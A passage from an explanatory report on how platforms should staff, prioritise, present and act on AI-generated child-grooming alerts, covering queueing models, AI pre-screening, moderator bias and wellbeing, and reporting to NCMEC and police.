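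Several of the model's assumptions don't fit grooming. It assumes that reviewers are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. Snap reversed 8,421 of the 130,139 account locks for child exploitation that users appealed against in the second half of 2025, though software may have made some of those decisions. The model also assumes that a post does the same harm every hour until the platform removes it. A single message can make grooming far more harmful, and banning the offender doesn't necessarily end the harm, because he may already have an image or be talking to the child on another app. The rule would therefore undervalue a review just before the harm and overvalue one that comes after it.

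When the queue is long, the rule also leaves weaker cases to the software, which for a grooming alert usually means that nothing happens. A platform should exempt alerts that suggest imminent harm from this rule. The decision on other alerts can still change, since the software can score the conversation again after the next message.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a language model that can pass questions to experts. The model's answer stands if it is likely enough to be right, and the required probability depends on the backlog. If at most one case leaves the queue at a time, the total waiting time while *b* cases are cleared is proportional to *b*(*b* + 1)/2. Doubling the backlog from 10 to 20 raises this figure nearly fourfold, from 55 to 210, so an extra case adds more waiting to a long queue than to a short one. In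 a test on medical questions, taking the queue into account made a large difference when the experts fell behind, but none when they kept up. The queueing model also assumes that experts are always right.

Another difficulty is that the software learns only from the cases it sends to moderators. In one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, text posts filled the queue and moderators never reviewed a video. With no evidence against videos, the software left them all up, although 95% were harmful. The researchers solved this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a type of post the software could not classify with confidence. A grooming detector could miss a new grooming tactic, or grooming in a less common language, for the same reason. Platforms should reserve some review time for uncertain cases, even when they are busy.

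### Which alert to open first

A platform can protect the children in most danger without hiring anyone by always reviewing urgent alerts first. Suppose a tenth of alerts show signs of immediate danger, such as a plan to meet. With 34 moderators, these alerts would wait 19 seconds on average instead of 53 minutes, and the others would wait 59 minutes. But this helps only the children whose danger the software recognises. If the urgent tenth includes 80 of the 99 real cases, the other 19 would still wait about an hour.

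Ofcom lists three ways to order a queue: by how many people will see an item, how serious the suspected harm is, and how likely the item is to break the rules. Facebook's simulations often rank posts by predicted views, which makes sense for public content. A grooming conversation is usually seen by only two people, so it would come last in a shared queue ordered by views. A better order for grooming alerts would combine the probability that the alert is correct with the harm that could happen while it waits.

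Strict priority can leave ordinary alerts waiting indefinitely. To prevent this, Makhijani and colleagues tested a score that rises with time:

priority = probability of needing escalation + *α* × waiting term

If the waiting term rises by one every hour and *α* is 0.1, an alert with a probability of 0.1 overtakes a new one with a probability of 0.9 after eight hours. If *α* is 0.4, it does so after two hours. In the simulation, a higher *α* led to fewer missed deadlines but slower reviews of the cases that needed escalation. For a grooming queue, it would be safer to apply the waiting term only to alerts without signs of immediate danger.

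The software should also combine alerts about the same user. In Facebook's system, two reports of one post at different times create two jobs. Duplicates could be much more common in grooming detection, because the software tests a conversation after every message and an offender may contact many children. If ten moderators each spend ten minutes on one of his conversations, each may see only a weak case, but one moderator who reads all ten can see the pattern. The combined case should keep the priority of its most urgent alert, and the moderator still has to consider every child in it.

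### Sharing moderators with user reports

Halevy and colleagues describe reviewers who handle users' complaints as well as content flagged by software. Snap received 1.74 million user reports of child sexual exploitation in the second half of 2025, or about 9,400 a day. At ten minutes each, these reports would occupy another 262 moderators beyond those handling AI alerts.

A user report may also be more likely to be correct than an AI alert. Snap took 47 enforcement actions for every 100 of these reports (one report may lead to several actions), while only 2% of the alerts in the SCoRL example are correct. If a platform adds thousands of alerts that are unlikely to be correct to the same queue, a child who asks for help may wait longer. But many children never report abuse, and those who do may report it late. It makes more sense to order cases by probability and urgency than to always put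 user reports or AI alerts first.

Makhijani and colleagues compared reviewing groups of cases in strict order of priority with giving each group a fixed share of reviewers' time. Strict ranking prevented more harm when staff were scarce, but fixed shares did better with more staff because strict ranking had ranked one important group last. A platform with a small team should therefore be wary of guaranteeing a share of reviews to low-risk alerts.

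Companies differ widely in how quickly they respond to user reports. eSafety figures carried by Medianet (2023) put the median response time at five minutes for public content on TikTok and 13 hours for direct messages on Discord. According to a later eSafety release, also from Medianet, Apple and YouTube couldn't say how long they took. The Week's *Big tech companies are still failing to tackle child abuse material online* (2026) reports that Snap cut its response time for child exploitation from 90 minutes to 11. Snap's own figures for user reports show a further fall during 2025, from about seven minutes to three, which the company attributes to better prioritisation and automation.

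### Languages, nights and surges

The waits in the staffing table apply only if any moderator can take any alert, which is impossible if they don't all speak the same languages. If the platform divides its 36 moderators into nine language teams of four, with equal shares of the work, the average wait rises from 3 minutes to 36 minutes. The total work and utilisation stay the same, but an idle moderator on the Spanish team can't help with a backlog in Vietnamese.

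Small languages are especially expensive to cover at night. Twenty alerts a day take only 200 minutes to review, but covering all 24 hours takes four moderators with six productive hours each, and they would spend 14% of those hours on alerts. A platform could give them other work that they can drop when an alert arrives, or share on-call staff with other companies.

Machine translation would be cheaper, but eSafety warns that it can lose context and cultural nuance, which matter in judging grooming. The regulator also notes that many grooming detection tools work only in English or a few other languages, so human moderators may be the main protection in other languages. In the 2023 figures, moderators covered 73 languages at TikTok and 12 at Twitter.

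Spare capacity matters during surges, even if the usual wait is acceptable. An extra 1,000 alerts, perhaps from a school holiday or a faulty software update, add 167 hours of work. A team of 40 clears them in 27 hours, while a team of 34 takes 38 days. Facebook used QUEST to rehearse such events by adding artificial jobs, for instance 200 hours' worth, to a queue. A platform can run the same exercise and decide in advance which alerts can wait and who can be called in.

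### Letting AI read the alerts first

A language model can read alerts at any hour and in many languages, so it could filter them before moderators see them. Meta already uses classifiers based on large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's private messages, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*, which covers the second half of 2025. Meta may act on the results automatically or send them to a person for review. eSafety gives no accuracy figures for these classifiers. It also reports that Discord ended a trial of language analysis for sexual extortion because the results weren't accurate enough.

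No published study seems to have tested how well an AI agent reviews grooming alerts. The nearest evidence is the 2026 Roblox chat study by Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, in which the best model found 71% of unsafe blocks of chat and wrongly flagged about 26% of safe ones. If a model did equally well on SCoRL's alerts and closed every alert it judged safe, moderators would have about 1,310 alerts to read instead of 4,870. The platform would need 36 moderators instead of 135, but the model would close 28 of the 99 real cases.

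That is worse than the higher threshold at the start of this section, which needed 30 moderators and lost 14 real cases. The threshold's figures were invented, so a platform should make this comparison with its own data before it pays for an AI reviewer. A model that kept 98% of the real cases and closed 80% of the false alerts would do better, losing only two cases and leaving work for 29 moderators. This may be hard to achieve, because every false alert has already triggered one detector and may trigger another that relies on the same clues.

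The model can help moderators without closing any cases itself. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes models that show moderators the relevant part of a policy and leave difficult judgments to them. If this cut the handling time per alert from ten minutes to seven, the platform would need 95 moderators, and a person would still read every alert. For now this is safer than letting the model close cases, although it saves less moderator time.

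A platform that lets AI close alerts needs people to check a random sample of the closed alerts. If the model closes about 3,560 alerts a day and 28 are real cases, moderators who check 100 a day will find about one real case every 30 hours. If it closes 3,820 and only two are real, they will find one about every 19 days. At ten minutes per alert, this takes about three moderators. Checking needs to continue after the first few weeks, because a new model or a change in how offenders behave could raise the number of missed cases without changing the number of alerts that reach the queue.

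## Designing what the moderator sees

A correct alert helps only if the moderator who reads it reaches the right conclusion. That judgement depends on how the software presents the evidence and on what the moderator expects after seeing earlier alerts.

After Sentinel flags a Roblox user, human reviewers examine the person's full chat history, friends list and games played, according to TechSpot. Roblox describes these reviewers as typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts. INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2025) reports that the team led by Diba Arjmandi, who heads the company's intelligence work on child exploitation, also watches for shifts in language and spikes in moderation activity. Arjmandi considers human review essential for borderline cases that depend on context. A small company is unlikely to employ reviewers with this background, so its software has to gather and organize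 more of the evidence for its moderators.

### What an alert should contain

| Information | Why the moderator needs it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be at risk | An adult may be talking to several children, and the latest conversation may not be the most dangerous one | The software may have mistaken the child for the adult |
| The messages that raised the score | The moderator can quickly check what the software reacted to | Picked out of a conversation, they look worse than they did in it |
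| The surrounding conversation | It may show that the two people are classmates or cousins | A short extract may leave out the message that explains everything |
| Both ages, and how the platform knows them | The same words mean different things between two children and between a child and an adult | A date of birth that someone typed in can look like a fact |
| Earlier alerts and user reports, with their outcomes | They can reveal a repeated approach to different children | A list of dismissed alerts can look like a criminal record |
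| Signs of urgency | A plan to meet or a request for an image calls for a decision now | Their absence doesn't make a conversation safe |
| The chance that the alert is correct | The moderator knows how much weight to give it | A raw score can look like a probability |

The last row matters because, as in the earlier example, a score of 0.99 can mean only a 1% chance of grooming, so a moderator who saw "99%" would be badly misled. A sentence such as "about 1 in 50 alerts like this one turn out to be grooming" is much safer, provided the platform has checked the figure against its own past decisions. If it has too few confirmed cases to do that, the alert should show a range or no number.

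The display should also show the evidence for a user's age. "Registered as 13, no other evidence" is more useful than "13". Showing the 50 messages before the alert is a reasonable default, since they take only about a minute to read, but the moderator should be able to open the rest of the conversation without asking anyone.

### One alert per message or one file per user

The simplest design sends a separate alert for each suspicious message. This is easy to build and lets moderators close each alert quickly, but grooming is a pattern across many messages. A running case file instead collects everything about one user as new evidence arrives. It should also include reports from other users. Roblox attributed 35% of the cases it detected in the first half of 2025 to its proactive approach, so most of its cases came from other sources.

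GGWP, a company that sells moderation software to game studios, offers a file of this kind. New chat goes into the existing record, and several moderators can work from it without repeating each other's reading. GGWP's *Early Detection That Protects Communities* (2025) claims that one customer had once spent up to five days reviewing chat histories by hand. This is a vendor's account of a single investigation, and GGWP doesn't say how long the same work takes with its product. Still, a five-day review could be too slow, because five days is more than half the average length of contact in the 44 convicted offenders' cases described earlier.

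Case files can make repeated alerts look like mounting evidence. In the million-conversation example, an alert from SCoRL raises the odds of grooming to about 1 to 48. If a second alert about the same conversation were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by 206 again, to about 4 to 1, or an 81% chance of grooming. But whatever caused the first false alert is usually still there and can cause more. Two teenagers who flirt every evening could trigger a dozen alerts and be no more likely to be involved in grooming than they were after the first.

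A repeat alert about an adult is stronger evidence when it involves a different child, though a person's ordinary way of writing can set off the detector with everyone they talk to. The adult's file should therefore record why moderators dismissed earlier alerts and mark which messages are new since the last review. A linked file for each child also helps, because several adults may be approaching the same child.

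### Why people miss rare cases

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

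*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of rare and common targets from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other things about as well when targets were rare, but they needed much more evidence before reporting one. There was no sign that professionals were less affected than novices. The average effect was very large, though probably somewhat inflated, because smaller studies reported bigger effects.

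Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, similar to the share of real cases in a grooming queue with 2% precision. If moderators missed 30% of the 99 real cases in SCoRL's daily alerts, they would dismiss about 30, while the detector misses only one. A more precise detector would save time and make real cases more common in the queue, which might make them easier for moderators to recognise.

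None of this evidence comes from people reading chats. Part of a moderator's work resembles visual search, because a few telling lines may lie among hundreds of harmless ones. The rest is closer to sorting, where the effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which participants who were not told whether their answers were right began to put milder examples into a category when it became rare. In a grooming queue, that would mean treating an awkward compliment as grooming, which leads to wrongful actions instead of missed cases.

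The direction in which people's standards drift seems to depend on feedback. Immediate feedback on every item was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect (the tendency to miss more targets when they are rare), probably because it keeps reminding people how rare the targets are. Moderators seldom learn whether a conversation they dismissed was really grooming, so their standards could drift in either direction, and a platform would need to measure which is happening.

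The software can also learn moderators' mistakes. If Roblox's analysts keep dismissing one kind of grooming, that kind will never enter Sentinel's violation index. Epping, Caplin and colleagues measured this effect with images of blood cells in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). When the combined labels of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells, image classifiers trained on those labels missed 24%.

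### Ignoring alarms and deferring to the machine

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alarms that are mostly false. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), students worked on another task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Most of the others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none.

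A moderator can't respond to only 2% of alerts, because each one needs a decision before it leaves the queue. Unlike the students, moderators also have no other task competing for their attention. Their fatigue is more likely to show up as shallow reading. A platform can check for this by measuring how long moderators spend on each alert and how often they close one without opening the earlier messages. A quick dismissal doesn't prove carelessness, though, since many false alerts are obvious.

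Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when the evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. After ten practice cases with correct suggestions, the radiologists read 40 more, 12 of which came with deliberately wrong suggestions.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
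|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong answer more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists had good reason to trust a system that had been right in every practice case. Moderators soon learn that most grooming alerts are false, so they may not defer to the alert itself. They are more likely to defer to a label that seems selective, such as "high confidence" or "low risk". A mistaken "high confidence" label could lead to a wrongful ban, and a mistaken "low risk" label could persuade a moderator to close a real case. A summary written by a language model could mislead moderators in the same way if they read it instead of the conversation.

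### Planting test cases

Adding to the queue some cases with known answers can counter the low-prevalence effect. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted cases on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. For half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T afterwards. The other students had a block of 50 extra displays in the middle, 25 of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms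 stayed below 2.2%.

When students in a second experiment looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. This is a serious limitation for detecting grooming, because if all the planted cases show an adult slowly befriending a child, moderators may get no better at recognising fast financial sextortion. The planted cases have to include different kinds of approach, several languages, and conversations that stop before anything explicit happens.

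Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that earlier work tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

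Epping and colleagues ran the test that most resembles moderation work, with 290 users of an app on which people compete to label medical images. Of the images without known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in test images that gave immediate feedback, and varied the share that were cancerous. When 20% of the test images were cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half were, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two error rates much closer together.

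Planting enough cases to change moderators' expectations would burden them and could harm innocent people. To raise the share of grooming in SCoRL's queue from 2% to 10%, a platform would have to add about 430 cases to the 4,870 daily alerts, increasing the workload by 9%. Each moderator would read about 3.6 grooming conversations a day instead of 0.7. If moderators became only one percentage point more likely to act on a false alert, they would act against 48 more innocent people a day.

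Planting a few test cases to measure performance is a better first step. Twenty a day would give 600 results a month, enough to estimate the whole team's miss rate to within about four percentage points if the rate is 30%. The platform could use closed cases with names and other identifying details changed. The software should reveal that a case was a test as soon as the moderator has decided, before anyone acts against a real account.

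### Scores, reasons and second opinions

To reduce automation bias, the software can hide its score and highlighted messages until the moderator has read the conversation and recorded a first judgement. The moderator then sees the software's evidence and may change the decision. Keeping both judgements lets the platform count how often the software corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

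Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea with 199 people who had to make meals lower in carbohydrates with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to choose before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing each suggestion with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Moderators who work under time pressure may resent the extra step too, so a platform could reserve it for cases that might lead to a ban or a report.

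The result also suggests that explanations can mislead moderators. The stored examples that Sentinel 2.0 can display should help a moderator spot a silly match, such as a quotation from a film. But seeing a child's question beside a similar one from a confirmed offender may make the resemblance seem more damning than it is. Showing the closest benign examples as well would make the comparison fairer.

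Before a serious action such as a permanent ban, a second moderator should review the case without knowing what the first one decided. In the earlier staffing example, independent second reviews would let through 12 of 240 wrongful actions a day. If second reviewers deferred to the first moderator in half the cases, about 126 would get through.

A second review before action does nothing for the real cases that the first moderator has already dismissed. Nor does asking more people always help. Suppose three moderators judge a case independently, each with probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

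*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three moderators judge a case independently and each has a 95% chance of being right, the majority is right 99% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, as might happen with a subtle case, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than one person. Epping and colleagues saw this in laboratory data. When 10% of cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes among seven people missed even more.

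They found a partial solution by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. They averaged nine people's estimates and used the test images to correct the tendency to guess too low:

ln(corrected odds) = *α* × ln(stated odds) + *β*

The researchers chose the values of *α* and *β* that brought the corrected figures closest to the known answers. When they corrected each person's estimates and then the group average, misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% for yes-or-no votes, and false alarms were about 3%. But correcting only the individual estimates raised individuals' miss rate to 58%. A platform with one moderator per alert therefore can't expect the same gain, though it could collect several estimates for its hardest cases.

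Platforms should also measure how often moderators agree, but the obvious measure is misleading. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 alerts and each judges 20 to be grooming, but only ten of those are the same. They agree on 980 alerts, or 98%, even though they disagree about half of the cases that matter. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

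Chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement here, so kappa is about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't prove that the moderators were right, because both might miss the same subtle cases. Agreement shows whether the written policy is clear enough for moderators to apply consistently, but the platform needs cases with known answers to check whether they apply it correctly.

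### What the work does to moderators

Three recent surveys show that many content moderators are in poor mental health, but differ on how many. The surveys are *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025), *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Participants | Recruitment | Result |
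|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one international company | The company's own staff passed on the link, and nobody received payment | 24% had moderate-to-severe distress |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries | Flyers in moderators' online groups, with $15 for taking part | 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
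| Gauthier and colleagues | 166 moderators, mainly in Asia and Latin America | Emails through a technology company's contractors, with $50 for taking part | 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48% above the one for depression |

The first two surveys used the same ten-question scale, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the gap between 24% and 55%. Working conditions probably explain some of it. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed moderators who described poor pay, expired work permits and wellness programmes that didn't help. Recruitment may also contribute, because people who have suffered are more likely to answer a flyer about mental health. The company survey reached 80% of the workforce, which limits that problem. But it left out anyone who had already quit, and Abdelkadir and colleagues found that former moderators were more distressed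 than current ones.

Questionnaires can also overstate how many people have a disorder. Gauthier and colleagues compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 technology support workers and data labellers. Five of the moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on a questionnaire, but trained clinical interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe than the other workers'. They also found current mood disorders about eight times as often among the moderators, although that ratio is very uncertain because the group was so small.

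The surveys give conflicting evidence on whether more exposure does more harm. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, hours of exposure per day didn't predict symptoms of PTSD or depression, but the analysis also adjusted for how upsetting people found their intrusive memories of the material. If exposure does harm by causing such memories, that adjustment would hide part of its effect, so it would be unwise to conclude that hours don't matter.

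Moderators have taken some of these complaints to court. In December 2024, The Guardian reported that doctors in Kenya had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators. The moderators weren't a random sample, so the number doesn't show how common PTSD is in the job. Thirty former Meta moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings over alleged trauma and exploitation, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) explains that the Kenyan dispute tests whether Meta is responsible for people it never formally employed, since the outsourcing firm Sama hired them. Elsewhere, Meta has settled a case over psychological injuries to moderators, and a Spanish court has ruled that a moderator's mental illness was work-related.

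Nearly all this evidence concerns mixed material, including graphic images and videos. Research on child abuse investigators is also mostly about images. Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues (2023), in *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material*, surveyed 500 American investigators and others exposed to CSAM. Strickland, Kloess and Larkin (2023), in *An exploration of the personal experiences of digital forensics analysts*, interviewed police analysts who work with it daily. Neither study shows how reading chats all day affects someone.

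Reading grooming text could be easier than reviewing images, because most alerts are false and there may be no images to see. In the SCoRL example, a moderator opens about 36 alerts a day, and on average fewer than one is real. But text may still be harmful. A reader may picture what a conversation describes, and in Gauthier and colleagues' survey, people who readily form mental images had more severe PTSD symptoms. A moderator may also follow a child's messages for an hour and never learn what happened next. A platform should survey its own grooming reviewers instead of assuming they resemble either image reviewers or ordinary office staff.

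### Protecting moderators

Limits on daily exposure and rotation between queues are the most obvious protections. Spence and DeMarco's results give some support for keeping distressing material from becoming a daily task, since moderators who saw it weekly or monthly were hardly more distressed than those who saw it less often. But the study surveyed moderators only once, so it can't show that rotation would improve their health. Rotation also requires more trained people. If each moderator worked on grooming alerts two days a week instead of five, the platform in the earlier example would need to train about 470 people instead of 190 and give them other work on the remaining days.

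More accurate alerts can increase the strain on each moderator. With the higher threshold in the earlier staffing example, 30 moderators would handle 85 real cases a day, or nearly three each instead of fewer than one. Moderators on a small specialist team for urgent alerts would each see even more. Workload limits should therefore cover the number of harmful conversations a moderator reads as well as the hours worked.

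*Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies finding that blurring and filtering images can reduce moderators' negative feelings without slowing their work. It also describes a study in which experienced moderators reported higher stress after seeing cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. For text conversations, a rough equivalent of blurring would be to collapse explicit messages under a neutral label and let moderators open them when needed. This could spare moderators some unnecessary reading, but it could also hide the line that decides a case, so a platform should test it with planted cases first.

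The evidence for counselling is mixed. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but were no less distressed in general. While 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, only 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. The worry may stop them from speaking openly in counselling, or distressed people may trust their employer less. Either way, an independent counsellor who reports nothing to managers is a sensible precaution.

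*When Testing AI Tests Us* notes that some moderators avoid counselling because they fear traumatising the counsellor. It also cites a survey in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, people who had told fewer others about their job had more severe symptoms. Platforms have to keep users' conversations confidential, but they can let moderators talk about what the work is like and schedule paid time for it.

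Savio and colleagues followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company, who could attend resilience training during paid working time. Among the 131 who completed all three surveys, average secondary trauma rose from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50, which could be chance, while burnout rose from 16.9 to 18.0. The researchers worked for TaskUs, and the study had no comparison group. More than half of the original participants had no third survey, some perhaps because they had left the job. The training may have worked, but the results could also be explained by careful screening of applicants and by struggling moderators dropping out of the surveys.

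## Acting on an alert, and the cost of acting wrongly

A moderator who thinks an alert may be correct has to choose a response, ranging from a short warning on the child's screen to an emergency call to the police. More serious steps usually need stronger evidence, but the moderator also has to consider whether a step will tip off an offender, and milder steps can be more likely to do so. An adult who receives a notice about his messages knows immediately that someone is watching, but he may not learn of a report to NCMEC until the police contact him.

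OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to write a response playbook that defines who reviews reports, how staff escalate urgent cases, what actions they can take and who can decide on them. The core of a grooming playbook might look like this.

| Response | Certainty needed | Can the platform undo it? | Could it tip off an offender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the child | Low | Mostly, though it may frighten the child or damage a friendship | Yes, if the child mentions it |
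| Limits on contact, such as holding back images or pausing a chat | Low to moderate | Yes, within minutes | Yes, unless the limit looks routine |
| Notice to the adult | Moderate | No, because he can't forget it | Yes |
| Suspension | Moderate for a few days, high for a permanent ban | It can restore the account, but not lost income or reputation | Yes |
| CyberTipline report | Evidence of a likely offence, with the law deciding when a report is compulsory | Only in part, by sending a correction | Not by itself |
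| Emergency call to police | Credible signs that a child is in immediate danger | No | Not until officers make contact |

An emergency call to the police is the gravest step, but it doesn't require the most certainty. If a child seems to be leaving to meet an adult tonight, spending an hour gathering more evidence could do far more harm than sending officers by mistake. The police do need specific details, such as a name, a place or a time.

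### Warning the child

A warning is probably the only response mild enough to send on every alert without waiting for a moderator. If the platform in the million-conversation example sent one for each of SCoRL's 4,870 daily alerts, about one innocent conversation in 210 would get a warning. A child who had 20 conversations a month would see a false warning roughly every ten months. That seems tolerable, but best friends and teenage couples, whose long chats probably trigger more false alerts, might see warnings every week and learn to ignore them.

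Since 98% of these warnings would be mistaken, their wording can't accuse anyone. A warning can remind the child that they may stop replying at any time, and include buttons to block or report the other person or to talk to someone.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some material for more specific advice in *From Vulnerable to Resilient*. They showed 51 parents and 23 teenagers ten simulated approaches by an online stranger. For each one, participants wrote one reply they thought would make a teenager more vulnerable and one they thought would be safer. The safer replies set boundaries, declined directly, showed awareness of the risk or avoided the request. Both kinds of reply changed as the approaches became more serious, so a warning about a request for a phone number should probably give different advice from one about a request for pictures.

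The survey recorded what people believe is safe, but nobody tested whether these replies would stop an offender. Zhang and colleagues point out that unwanted sexual approaches most often come from people who seem harmless or who already know the teenager in person. A warning about "strangers" could therefore reassure a child who is talking to a dangerous acquaintance.

The evidence that such warnings work is weak. Meta announced in July 2025 that teenagers had blocked accounts a million times in June, and reported another million, after seeing its safety notices. This shows that children use the buttons, but Meta gave no comparison with teenagers who saw no notice, and many children block unwelcome contacts anyway, as three quarters of those in Thorn's survey did. The figures also don't show how many of the blocked accounts belonged to offenders.

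### Warning the adult

Researchers know more about warning people who look for abuse images. Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania evaluated a warning and chatbot that Pornhub showed to British users who searched for such images. They reported in 2024 that in 82% of sessions with a warning, the user didn't appear to search for abuse images again. The trial had no randomized control group, and some users may have continued on another site.

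OpenAI introduced a similar measure in ChatGPT in November 2026. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes it as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people toward help. When someone tries to find abusive material, the warning explains the consequences, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, during which specialist support stays available. According to Newsroom America, repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. Scanlan was among the experts who advised on the approach. It is too soon after OpenAI's announcement to know whether the measure changes behaviour.

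A chat platform shouldn't copy this sequence for grooming. A groomer, unlike someone searching for images through a chatbot, is talking to a child, and after a warning he can press the child to stay silent, delete messages or continue on another app. Before removing the conversation from view, the platform has to save a copy for investigators.

A notice to the adult makes more sense when the moderator has found clumsy behaviour and no sign of sexual intent. A youth coach who sends players private messages late at night may only need to hear that the platform's rules discourage it. The moderator can keep the case open and see whether he stops.

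### Pausing contact

Limits on contact can protect a child while a moderator is still reviewing the alert. A platform might hold back images between two users, stop an adult from starting new chats with children, or pause one conversation.

Pausing every conversation that triggers an alert would do more harm than it prevents, under the invented figures used earlier, in which a pause did 20 units of harm to an innocent pair and prevented 700 in a real case. Pausing all 4,870 conversations would prevent about 69,000 units and cause about 95,000. If the platform paused only the most urgent tenth, and these included 80 of the 99 real cases, it would prevent 56,000 units and cause about 8,000. Ending each pause as soon as a moderator clears the case would reduce the harm further, provided the queue is short.

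A sudden pause in one conversation is easy to notice and can reveal that the platform suspects the adult. A limit that applies to everyone, such as a rule that adults can't send images to children they have no established connection with, doesn't reveal whom the platform suspects. If a moderator pauses a chat, the child should get a warning at the same time, because the adult may try to reach them elsewhere.

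Suspension goes further, since it also protects other children the adult is contacting. The moderator should save the messages and account records first, and check for other accounts that seem to belong to the same person. If a child is still talking to an offender, the platform shouldn't decide by itself to leave his account open so that the police can gather more evidence.

### From the platform to the police

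When a US company files a CyberTipline report, NCMEC tries to locate the people involved and sends the case to police in that area, often abroad. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* summarises a 2024 study of how well this worked. The researchers interviewed 66 people from technology companies, police forces and civil society, and spent three days at NCMEC. Many interviewees considered the system enormously valuable, and it had led to rescues and arrests. But police were overwhelmed and struggled most to decide which reports to investigate first.

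Two reports might each describe a user who uploaded a single abusive image, with nothing to show that one could lead nowhere and the other to a man who was abusing a child at the time. Many companies made reports harder to tell apart by leaving fields blank, sometimes because executives wouldn't assign engineers to connect their systems properly to NCMEC's.

Suppose a police unit receives 150 reports a week, 30 of them about children in current danger, and can investigate 100. If the officers can't tell which reports are urgent, they will reach only about 20 of the 30 children that week. If platforms stop sending 60 reports that police can't use, the officers can investigate all 90 remaining. Better information in the original 150 would have a similar effect, because officers could investigate the 30 urgent ones first. An operator who files every doubtful case "to be safe" may therefore delay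 help for a child on another platform.

In 2016 a federal appeals court held that NCMEC is a governmental entity or agent. This made NCMEC reluctant to put best practices in writing, because telling companies what to look for could turn their voluntary searches into government searches that need a warrant. In 2021 another appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the platform has already viewed it. When a company didn't record whether anyone had viewed a file, neither NCMEC nor the police could open it without a warrant.

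The second ruling is a practical reason for human review of grooming alerts. Investigators may need a warrant just to see what an automatically filed report is about, but may not need one if a moderator has already read the conversation and recorded exactly which messages and files they viewed.

According to the Stanford researchers, police can do more with a report if it contains:

- information about the suspect, including location and the internet address used for an upload
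- information about the victim, including location
- the chat or file itself, since a hash alone isn't enough
- the time of the incident, and an explanation of what that time refers to.
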